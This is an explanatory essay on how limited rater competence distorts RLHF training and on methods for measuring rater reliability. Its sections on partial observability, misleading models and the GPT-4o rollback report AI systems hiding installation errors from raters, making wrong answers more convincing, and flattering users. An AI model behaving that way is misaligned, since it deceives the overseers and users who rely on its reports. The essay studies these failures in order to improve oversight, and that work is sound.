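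Shapira and colleagues also derive how much any flaw spreads:

change in share = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of answers with the flaw before training, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) among those answers, and m₀ is the same average among the others. The flaw becomes more common whenever m₁ is larger than m₀. If the model never produces the flaw, p is 0 and training has nothing to amplify.

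### Raters who see only part of what happened

Sometimes a rater misses an error because nobody has shown it to her. For example, an AI agent that installs software may run many commands, while the rater sees only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in this situation. In their theory, the rater compares two logs, assigns a probability to everything that could have produced each one, and tends to choose the log with the higher expected value. The training algorithm assumes that she saw everything. With unlimited comparisons, it learns how good the agent's behavior looks to her, which may differ from how good it is.

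In one of their examples, an agent tries to install a program called CUDA and can hide the error messages if the installation fails. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have hidden a failure or may never have tried. Suppose a success is worth 2, no attempt 0, a visible failure −2 and a hidden failure −3. The installation works 60 percent of the time, and when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the agent hid a failure.

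| | True average value | Average value as it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 0.9 |
| Don't try | 0 | −0.75 |

In this example, training favors hiding errors unless the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds. Once the agent always hides its failures, the true chance is 100 percent. Lang and colleagues note that the problem would disappear if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, but they consider those conditions unrealistic.

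They define two ways for training to go wrong, each in comparison with the best possible behavior:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the agent's performance more, and its behavior looks better to her.
- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the agent's performance less, but its true performance is worse.

The second can happen when an installation succeeds but the log doesn't show it. A skeptical rater assumes it didn't happen, so the agent learns to print a long report, even though the rater would prefer not to read one.

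Their main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log. If no behavior both looks best and is best, then the behavior that training favors must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Switching from the best behavior to the best-looking one raises the apparent value and lowers the true value, so the gap between them grows. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the overestimate must rise or the underestimate must fall. The proof does not assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone.

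A developer who knew what the rater believes when she sees each log could build those beliefs into the algorithm. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best behavior. It worked in three, though they attributed one success to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing error messages, so the rater's choices can't show how much she values each case separately. The algorithm can therefore value suppression far too highly and still predict all her choices correctly, and more comparisons would not correct this.

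Without such ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes in the learned values. But beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complicated system. The belief that matters most here is how likely the rater thinks it is that something went wrong without her noticing, which is also a kind of self-assessment.

The woman with the two medicines can read both answers in full but can't tell which is true, so the theory applies to her only by analogy, with the truth as the part she can't see. The theory also assumes that a rater consistently allows for what she might be missing, and someone who overrates her own knowledge doesn't allow for enough.

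### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether people really do approve more wrong answers after this kind of training. They used two tasks, with 250 questions in each:

- **Reading:** the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
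- **Programming:** the model wrote a program to solve a problem. The ten evaluators, all students with experience in the programming language, had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases of their own.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

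| | Reading, judgments of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate with training, but false approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first reading setup and by 18.3 in programming. In that reading setup, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed. They put no less effort into checking the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them.

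Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or quoted irrelevant evidence when it argued for a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. Training also made the programming model's code harder to follow, so evaluators had to depend on their own tests. One evaluator was certain that a faulty program was correct. The program passed all four tests the evaluator wrote, but only 26.8 percent of the full test set.

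The evaluators also reported their confidence. After the model's training, they approved more wrong reading answers with 100 percent confidence, while in programming most of the increase was at 75 percent. The payment scheme makes the programming figures hard to interpret. An evaluator earned $9 for a correct judgment with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one with full confidence, and $2 for saying she was unsure. Someone who had no idea could therefore expect to earn $5 on average by reporting full confidence, compared with $2 for saying she was unsure. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage people from answering "unsure", and they warn against reading the ratings as true probabilities.

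#### The reexamination

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and concluded that flaws in the setup may explain much of the original result. In the reading task, the training code gave the model only a small fraction of each story. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 86 to 89 percent as insufficient.

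The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so they had no way to check the argument against the text. Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper doesn't mention this, although a table in its appendix does list the reward model's inputs without the story. Trained this way, the model could learn to sound right but could hardly learn which answers were correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

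They then ran a corrected version of the Chatbot Arena setup. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replaced the old language model with a newer one that could handle long texts, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas in the original setup it stayed at about 50. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy hardly improved, so access to the full story explains most of the gain. But even with the shortened stories, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new language model or the new prompts must have removed that part of the original pattern.

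Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the other reading setup, or the programming task. They found that the programming task's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. They suspect the length limit encouraged dense code, but would be surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the programming result.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the rewards to be flawed. They left out the story to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, and they never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded it for deceiving. They also said many training programs shorten texts, though they accepted that the largest companies can probably afford not to.

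The reply is only partly convincing. Hurried raters do approve claims they haven't checked, but a person with three minutes and the story can still catch some false quotations, while a reward model without the story can't catch any. Hiding most of the story from the model being trained also doesn't imitate a rater's limits. The reading results therefore show what can happen when a reward carries almost no information about the truth, but they are a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads people.

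The programming result is stronger because the reward there, passing two easy tests, measured something real. It agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). But only ten people evaluated the programs, and the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself, and these misled evaluators far less, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

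The model in the corrected run is right 72 percent of the time, but nobody has measured how convincing its wrong answers are, which the human study was meant to do. Training can make a model more accurate while making its remaining errors harder to spot, as the three types of medical answer illustrate.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Raters tend to miss more errors in assertive answers, and reward models can develop a similar weakness. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested this by adding random confidence scores to almost 3,000 pairs of answers. Scores from 7 to 10 counted as high and scores from 0 to 3 as low. The table gives the results for ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2, a language model that can also score answers because it was trained by direct preference optimization.

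| How often it preferred | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The worse answer, with no confidence scores | 8% | 25% |
| The worse answer, when it had the high score and the better answer had the low one | 59% | 36% |
| The high-confidence copy of a good answer | 97% | 60% |
| The high-confidence copy of a bad answer | 87% | 59% |

The last two rows compare an answer with itself, so the confidence score alone caused the difference. The score was often enough to reverse a choice that the reward model ArmoRM otherwise got right.

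Raters probably didn't directly teach the reward models to favor high confidence scores, because preference datasets seldom contain numerical scores. The reward models may have extended a preference for assertive wording to these scores, which raters had hardly ever judged. Language models trained with such rewards also gave higher confidence scores. On a set of common-sense questions, two models gave a wide range of scores before preference training and mostly high ones afterwards. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the training also changed other things.

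The researchers tried two corrections. One retrains the reward model so that a good answer scores higher with high confidence and a bad answer scores higher with low confidence. The other removes the confidence score, has the reward model judge the answer alone, and then adjusts the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer alone, the average is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the reward for an answer that scores 1 point above average, and subtracts 0.8 from the reward for one that scores 1 point below.

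Both corrections brought the models' stated confidence closer to their accuracy. On school mathematics problems, for example, the first reduced the average gap by 6.44 percentage points for one model and also raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. But both rely on raters' choices, or on a reward model trained on those choices, to identify good answers, and neither uses gold answers. If most raters pick the fluent wrong answer about the liver, both methods will teach the model to be confident in it.

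### When users' approval became a reward

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

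The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. User approval had also helped train the model, so relying on it again to judge the result couldn't reveal a problem that users didn't notice.

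OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It had made several changes at once and did not report how the model behaved with each one removed, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Users' approval differs from paid raters' labels. A paid rater usually compares two answers to someone else's question and follows the developer's instructions, which may put accuracy first. A user reacts to one answer, for any reason she likes, and may have a stake in what it says. If she has already taken the two medicines together, she will be glad to read that they are safe together. She knows better than any rater what she wanted from the answer, and she may eventually learn whether the advice was good, but probably long after she rated it. A developer can test paid raters on questions with known answers, but can rarely do the same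 with a user's private question.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophantic models when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, but they did not test this. They reason that a person who asks a question based on a false belief will probably judge the answers by that same belief, so an answer that agrees with it will seem correct to her.

One experiment tested whether existing reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. It added a mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The experiment involved no raters, so it can't show where this preference came from.

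Shapira and colleagues then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Optimizing harder, by choosing from more answers, made the chosen answer agree with the user's mistake more often on questions where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also calculated the smallest penalty that would stop a flaw from spreading, which is log(m₁ / m₀) / β. In the example of the three types of answer, with β = 1, the developer would subtract about 1.4 from the reward of every fluent wrong answer. The share of fluent wrong answers would then stay at 5 percent, and correct answers would rise to 88 percent instead of 77. They have not yet tried this penalty in training. To use it against sycophancy, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false.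 To use it on the answer about the liver, the developer would need someone who can tell that the answer is wrong.

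## Measuring raters' competence instead of asking them

A developer can measure how often a rater is right, without relying on her opinion of herself, by including some pairs of answers for which the developer already knows the better one. The developer can then use the result to decide whether to keep her, which pairs to give her and how much weight to give her choices.

### Checks with gold answers

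Developers mix pairs that have gold answers into the ordinary work, in the same format, so that raters can't tell which pairs are tests. A rater's score on these pairs estimates her accuracy on the rest, provided the two sets are alike.

A short test makes many mistakes. Suppose a developer keeps every rater who gets more than 70 percent of the gold questions right.

| Gold questions | A 60% rater passes | An 80% rater fails |
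|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 32% |
| 20 | 13% | 20% |
| 50 | 5% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |

Telling the two raters apart reasonably well takes about 50 gold questions. If one pair in twenty is a gold question, a rater has to judge 1,000 pairs to see 50 of them. A developer who wants to know how well a rater judges medicines needs about 50 gold questions on medicines. Each gold question also takes time the rater could have spent on a pair with no known answer. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, by Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, analyses this trade-off.

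Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred. To find candidates cheaply, they pick the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain, and suggest having experts check them. Among the 10 percent of pairs the reward model was most certain about, it agreed with the human labels over 90 percent of the time on most of the six datasets they examined.

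They tested such questions on 90 raters and compared them with questions that told the rater which option to select, a common way to catch people who aren't reading. Raters who got every gold question right were more accurate on the ordinary pairs than raters who missed at least one. This gap was larger than the one for the instructed questions, which are easier to spot.

Pairs chosen this way are mostly easy, though, so they are better at catching careless raters than ignorant ones. A conscientious rater who knows nothing about drug interactions could pass. A reward model trained on ratings from people who fall for fluent answers may also assign high confidence to a fluent wrong one, so the expert check is important.

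If raters get a bonus for passing the test, they may also adapt to it by working only hard enough to pass. If their effort were fixed, adding gold questions would make wrong verdicts exponentially rarer. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that when raters adjust their effort, the variance of the verdict falls only about as fast as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would reduce the variance by a factor of about 2.4.

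Gold questions only work where someone knows the answer. A pharmacist can write them for common drug combinations but not for a combination that no one has studied, and a rater's good score on the common ones is weak evidence that they can judge the unstudied one. If the expert gets a gold answer wrong, raters who answer correctly will lose points.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

Once a developer has measured several raters, she can give the better ones more say. Suppose the raters judge a pair independently, and before they vote either answer is equally likely to be the better one. A rater who is right with probability p is p / (1 − p) times as likely to choose A when A is better as when B is better. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, so

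odds that A is better = (product of p / (1 − p) over raters who chose A) / (product of p / (1 − p) over raters who chose B)

Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and each vote then counts

weight = log( p / (1 − p) )

The weight is 0 for a rater who is right 50 percent of the time, 0.41 at 60 percent, 1.39 at 80 percent and 2.20 at 90 percent. Below 50 percent it is negative, because a rater who is usually wrong is informative if you reverse her choices.

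Suppose one rater is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time. If the two weaker raters both disagree with the stronger one, their combined weight is 0.81 against her 2.20, so the developer should follow her. She will be right in 80 percent of such cases. At least six raters at 60 percent would have to agree with each other to outweigh her.

Suppose the developer asks the raters for their accuracy instead of measuring it, and all three say 90 percent. When the two weaker raters both disagree with the stronger one, they now outvote the stronger one by 4.39 to 2.20. The developer will be 90 percent sure of the weaker raters' answer, which is right only 20 percent of the time in these cases. Over all pairs, believing the raters lowers accuracy from 90 percent to 79 percent.

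Measured accuracy can also mislead if the test is short. A rater who answers all ten gold questions correctly would get an infinite weight and overrule everyone else. Adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each rater's record lowers this rater's weight to 2.40. The formula also gives a rater the same weight on every subject, so a pharmacist who is excellent on medicines would get too much weight on astrophysics.

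### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating accuracy when there are no gold answers. In a simple form, it works like this:

1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy by how often she matches these provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.
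4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

This sounds circular, but the pattern of agreement really does contain information about accuracy. If two raters choose independently and are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the share of pairs on which they agree, a₁₂, satisfies

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

With three raters there are three such equations and three unknowns, and the solution for the first rater is

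(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

The rater at 90 percent agrees with each of the weaker raters on 58 percent of pairs, and the weaker raters agree with each other on 52 percent. The formula then gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90 percent, so the developer has identified the best rater without knowing any of the correct answers.

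The calculation needs a lot of data. The two weaker raters would have to judge about 2,500 of the same pairs before their 52 percent agreement was clearly distinguishable from chance. It also requires assuming that raters are mostly better than chance, because accuracies of 10, 40 and 40 percent would produce the same agreement rates.

Shared errors distort the estimates more. Suppose the two weaker raters are still right 60 percent of the time, but both always choose the more fluent answer, so they agree on every pair. Each still agrees with the best rater on 58 percent of pairs. The formula now estimates the best rater's accuracy at 58 percent and the other two raters' at 100 percent, so the developer would ignore the only rater who knows the subject.

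Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied a version of the method to preference data. They estimated how often each rater says "A", "B" or "tie" for each possible true answer, so they could identify someone who calls everything a tie. In training, they gave more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agreed. By their formula, a unanimous pair counts about 1.7 times as much as one on which five equally reliable raters split three to two.

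They compared this with dropping the labels the raters themselves were least confident in. The table shows how often a small model beat an older GPT-4 model on two benchmarks, as judged by an AI. The small model was trained by direct preference optimization on 10,461 pairs from 227 raters.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority labels | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
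| Least confident labels removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Labels from estimated reliability | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| The same, with weights for agreement | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full method did best, but on Arena-Hard, removing unconfident labels worked almost as well as using estimated reliability without the weights, so the raters' confidence carried some useful information. The new labels also classed 29 percent of pairs as ties, up from 12 percent, and Huang and colleagues left ties out of training, so part of the gain may come from discarding close calls. The reliability estimates for raters who had judged very few pairs were unstable and often far too low. Without gold answers, the experiment can't show whether the labels became more accurate or only more consistent. The extra weight for unanimous pairs would also reinforce any mistake that all the raters made.

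Disagreement can reflect taste as well as error. If most raters like short answers and a few like long ones, the method will score those few as unreliable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that developers can't work out how different preferences are distributed among raters from choices between two answers alone. They would need rankings of at least three answers.

### Reliability inside the reward model

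Instead of settling on labels first, a developer can estimate the raters' reliability and the rewards together. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes two ways to add a rater's reliability to the Bradley–Terry formula. With d as the difference in reward between A and B, they are:

P(she picks A) = q × σ(d) + (1 − q) × σ(−d)

P(she picks A) = σ(k × d)

The first is the earlier formula for flipped labels, with a separate flip rate, 1 − q, for each rater. In the second, k measures how strongly a rater responds to a difference in quality, and k = 0 means the rater is guessing. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses a model of the second kind to learn rewards and raters' competence jointly from the raters' comparisons.

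The first version, which uses q, suits a rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button, however obvious the answer, while the second, which uses k, suits one who has trouble only with close calls. With q at 0.8 and k at 0.5, they give nearly the same result when A is better by 1 point, with raters choosing A 64 percent of the time in the first version and 62 percent in the second. When A is better by 4 points, the figures are 79 and 88 percent. Neither version suits a rater who judges most subjects well but is always misled by fluent answers about medicines.

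Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, propose adjusting the formula to account for how well a rater's feedback should match her true preferences, given her knowledge and judgment. If a developer knows that raters can only guess about drug interactions, she could set k to 0 for pairs of answers on that topic, and the raters' choices on them would no longer train the reward model to favor fluency. The reward model would then learn how much to value accuracy from the pairs that raters can judge. When Singhal and colleagues tested their adjustment where feedback was likely to be unreliable, the resulting models placed more value on factual accuracy than models from existing methods did.

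It is hard to find out how reliable raters are on each kind of pair. If a developer sets k too low for a subject the raters understand, she throws away good labels, and if she sets it too high, the errors remain. For some subjects, she can use gold questions to set k. For others, she has to rely on a theory about the raters, and their choices alone may fit several theories equally well. In *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré study this ambiguity and look for ways to work with a less exact account of what evaluators believe.

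### Paying for honest confidence

Developers can also ask raters for a probability with each choice and pay them according to how good the probabilities turn out to be. The payment has to make honesty the best policy. If the Brier score is the penalty, a rater who states a probability s when her true chance of being right is p can expect to lose

p × (1 − s)² + (1 − p) × s² = p × (1 − p) + (s − p)²

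The first term on the right doesn't depend on what she says, and the second is smallest when s equals p. A rater who is right 60 percent of the time expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 60 percent and 0.33 for saying 90 percent. A payment rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Simpler penalties can reward raters for exaggerating their confidence. If a rater thinks she has a 60 percent chance of being right, and she loses 1 − s when right and s when wrong, where s is the confidence she states, she would expect to lose 0.48 by saying 60 percent but only 0.40 by saying 100 percent.

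The Brier score gives a rater a reason to report what she believes, but it can't make the belief accurate. An overconfident rater who is right 60 percent of the time may sincerely think she is right 90 percent of the time. She expects an average penalty of 0.09 if she says 90 percent and 0.18 if she says 60 percent, so she says 90 percent. Her actual average penalty is 0.33. The score is useful against raters who bluff, but bonuses failed to improve people's estimates of their scores with AI, as described earlier, which suggests that bluffing is often not the main problem.

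Raters also have little incentive to avoid small distortions. If the penalties are in dollars, a rater who believes 60 percent but says 65 loses, on average, a quarter of a cent per question.

A developer can still use a rater's past statements of confidence. If she was right on 60 percent of the gold questions on which she claimed 90 percent confidence, the developer can treat her 90 percent as 60 percent from then on. This corrects her calibration but not her metacognitive sensitivity.

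All this requires a known outcome. *How many crowdsourced workers should a requester hire?* describes studies that paid workers for predictions using a proper scoring rule, and another that paid workers who analysed texts according to how similar their answers were to each other's. Paying for similarity doesn't require known correct answers, but it gives a rater who knows the right answer a reason to report the popular one instead.

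### Selecting raters by how well they know themselves

A developer might also test whether applicants can estimate their own scores and hire those who can. *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing* (Gadiraju, 2017) reports two experiments on this idea, which Gadiraju and colleagues ran on CrowdFlower, a website for small paid tasks.

In one experiment, 300 workers classified five tweets as positive, negative or neutral and then guessed how many they had got right. Of the 110 who got at least four right, 70 guessed their score to within one. The researchers invited these 70 to classify 30 more tweets, and the 50 who did so got about 94 percent right. Another 50 workers, who only needed to get four of the five test tweets right to qualify, averaged about 78 percent.

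The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first group had to come back for the main task after a wait, while the second group started at once. People who return may be more diligent. Gadiraju acknowledges this but thinks the difference in scores is too large for this to matter. A large difference doesn't rule this out, though, especially since scores varied much more in the second group, as they would if that group included some careless workers.

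The other experiment avoided the problem. A hundred workers checked whether the descriptions in car advertisements matched the pictures. They answered nine questions, estimated their score, and went straight on to ten more advertisements. The 64 workers who got at least 70 percent of the first nine questions right averaged 84 percent on the next ten. The 49 of them who had also estimated their score to within one averaged almost 90 percent. These averages imply that the other 15 averaged only about 66 percent, but the reported spread of scores is too narrow for that, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

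Gadiraju presents the selection as a remedy for the Dunning–Kruger effect, but in the tweet experiment it could not have removed anyone for overconfidence. A worker who got four out of five right could overestimate their score by at most one, which the rule allowed. The 40 workers it removed must have underestimated their scores by at least two. Perhaps they had guessed some answers, got lucky, and knew it. If so, the extra question helped because a five-question test is short enough to pass by luck, and a longer test without it might have worked as well.

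The rule is also easy to beat. Gadiraju says that workers should know their self-assessment counts, since otherwise they may inflate it to get the job. But a worker who knows the rule can answer "four," which is within one of any passing score. The method adds only one question per applicant, but it reduced the share of applicants who qualified from 37 to about 23 percent in one experiment and from 64 to 49 percent in the other.

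### Whether practice makes raters better

Developers would have less need to select raters if raters improved by doing the work. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people who labeled dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were psychologists or communication experts, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. They chose from 20 techniques of influence, such as flattery. Each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others over two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

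| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about answers, out of 5 | 3.67 | 3.92 |
| Minutes per text | 6.56 | 5.86 |
| Agreement, everyone | 0.319 | 0.327 |
| Agreement, experts | 0.383 | 0.405 |
| Agreement, non-experts | 0.290 | 0.286 |

An agreement score of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators became faster and rated their own competence higher, but their agreement hardly changed. Every group became more certain, including the non-experts, whose agreement did not improve at all. On a separate questionnaire about workload, however, the annotators rated their performance lower than before.

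Markiewicz and colleagues also used the early and late labels to teach language models the task. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was given 30 labeled examples, its overlap with the annotators' labels on the main set of texts was 0.521 if the examples had early labels and 0.536 if they had late ones. They take this as a sign of better data, but the same people labeled the main set, so the late labels may match it better only because the annotators had settled into habits. The study had no gold answers and no group that skipped the practice, so it can't show whether anyone became more accurate. A developer who sees raters grow more confident with experience shouldn't assume they have also become more accurate.

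### Skipping, routing and training

A developer who knows that raters are weak on a subject can let them skip pairs of answers they can't judge, send those pairs to specialists, or train the raters. Suppose she has 1,000 pairs, of which 200 are about medicines. The raters are right on 80 percent of the other 800 but only 40 percent of those about medicines, because they prefer the more fluent answer. A rater's label costs $1 and a specialist's costs $10.

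| | Labels | Right overall | Right on medicines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,000 | 72% | 40% | $1,000 |
| Raters skip half the medicine pairs | 900 | 76% | 40% | $900 |
| Specialists who are 90% accurate judge the medicine pairs | 1,000 | 82% | 90% | $2,800 |
| Training brings raters to 70% on medicines | 1,000 | 78% | 70% | $1,000 plus training |

Letting raters skip pairs is the cheapest option, but here it leaves the remaining medicine labels as misleading as before. The raters recognize that they can't judge half the pairs. They feel sure about the other half but are usually wrong. If the developer instead removes all 200 pairs because gold questions show that raters do badly on medicines, she no longer relies on them to recognize what they can't judge. But the reward model then learns nothing directly about medicines and has to extrapolate from other subjects.

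Raters also need a reason to skip. If they earn nothing for a skipped pair, they will guess. Suppose a rater earns $1 for a correct answer to a gold question, nothing for a wrong one and 70 cents for skipping it. To earn the most, she should skip whenever she thinks her chance of being right is below 70 percent. The developer has to limit the number of skips, or someone could earn 70 cents each time without reading anything. As with the Brier score, the rater's choice depends on what she thinks her chances are, so an overconfident rater will skip too rarely.

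Routing takes the decision away from the rater. It costs the most in this example, and it works only if the developer can sort pairs by subject and find people who are better at judging them. A qualification is only a rough guide, because a pharmacist may know a lot about common drug interactions but little about cancer treatment. Gadiraju found that workers who did well on logic questions also gave pictures more of the tags that other workers chose, but he warns against assuming that competence carries over from one type of task to another. The developer should therefore test specialists with gold questions too.

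Training is worthwhile if the raters stay long enough and their mistakes follow a pattern that someone can correct. The 1999 logic packet took ten minutes, but it taught a single rule that applied to every problem. Drug interactions have no such rule, so a rater may need to learn many separate facts, or learn to look them up. The evidence is mixed on whether poor performers improve with practice and feedback. Gadiraju cites a study by Schlösser and colleagues that found no such improvement and one by Miller and Geraci that suggests they do improve. He also cites his own experiments, in which training improved workers' performance on small online tasks.

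A developer can test whether training worked by training a random half of the raters and then giving all of them the same new gold questions. The fluent answer should be right on some of these questions, because a rater who has merely learned to distrust fluency will get those wrong while doing well on the trick questions.

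## Judging answers beyond the rater's own skill

The woman with the two medicines can't check the pharmacology herself, so she has to decide which answer to trust. A juror is in much the same position when two expert witnesses contradict each other. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a layperson can have good reason to believe one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

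1. the arguments the two experts give
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments of the experts by third parties, including credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

The experts' arguments are hard for a novice to use because many of the statements in them are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that she can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Goldman thinks it is some sign of greater expertise if one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves points unanswered. He puts much less trust in quick, smooth replies, since a well-coached witness can give those too. Two AI answers to the same question usually don't respond to each other, so the rater has no rebuttals to compare and is left mostly with smoothness, which a language model can produce whether or not the answer is right.

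Fluent text can also imitate credentials, for instance by citing a hospital guideline, though she can look up whether the guideline exists. Interests and track records are harder to fake. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of reports funded by drug companies. Readers could use that difference to judge the reports, but interests and track records don't help her choose between two answers from the same model, because both come from the same training.

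Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a novice can sometimes check whether a prediction came true. For example, someone who can't calculate when an eclipse will happen can still watch for it at the predicted time from the right place. If the two answers came from different models, the developer could tell the rater how often each model had been right on gold questions about medicines.

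She could also ask a second chatbot. Goldman shows with Bayes' rule that its agreement should change her mind only if it is more likely to agree when the first chatbot is right than when the first is wrong. Its agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

P(second agrees, if the first is right) / P(second agrees, if the first is wrong)

Suppose she starts with no opinion, and the first chatbot and each of the second chatbots in the table are right 80 percent of the time.

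| Second chatbot | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Chance that their shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Makes similar mistakes | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Copy of the first | 100% | 100% | 80% |

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that agreement without independence is always worthless. He argues that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. One possible exception is followers who chose their leader because of a good record. A copy of a chatbot makes no such choice, so Goldman's conclusion seems to hold there.

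A novice can try to settle a question herself or judge how reliable the experts are, as *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out. Goldman focused on judging the experts, because a novice has so little chance of settling the question. Researchers on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, try to improve that chance by giving the rater something small enough to check.

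### Critiques that point to a flaw

A developer can have a model critique an answer. If the critique of a program names an input on which the program fails, the rater can check this by running the program on that input, even if she lacks the skill to find the input herself. One such input might have changed the mind of the evaluator in Wen and colleagues' experiment who was certain that a faulty program was correct.

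Critics can also object to correct answers. Suppose 40 percent of answers contain a serious error, and a critic objects to 90 percent of those and to half of the correct ones.

| What the rater does | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 60% |
| Accepts every objection | 66% |
| Judges objections correctly 70% of the time | 76% |
| Always judges objections correctly | 96% |

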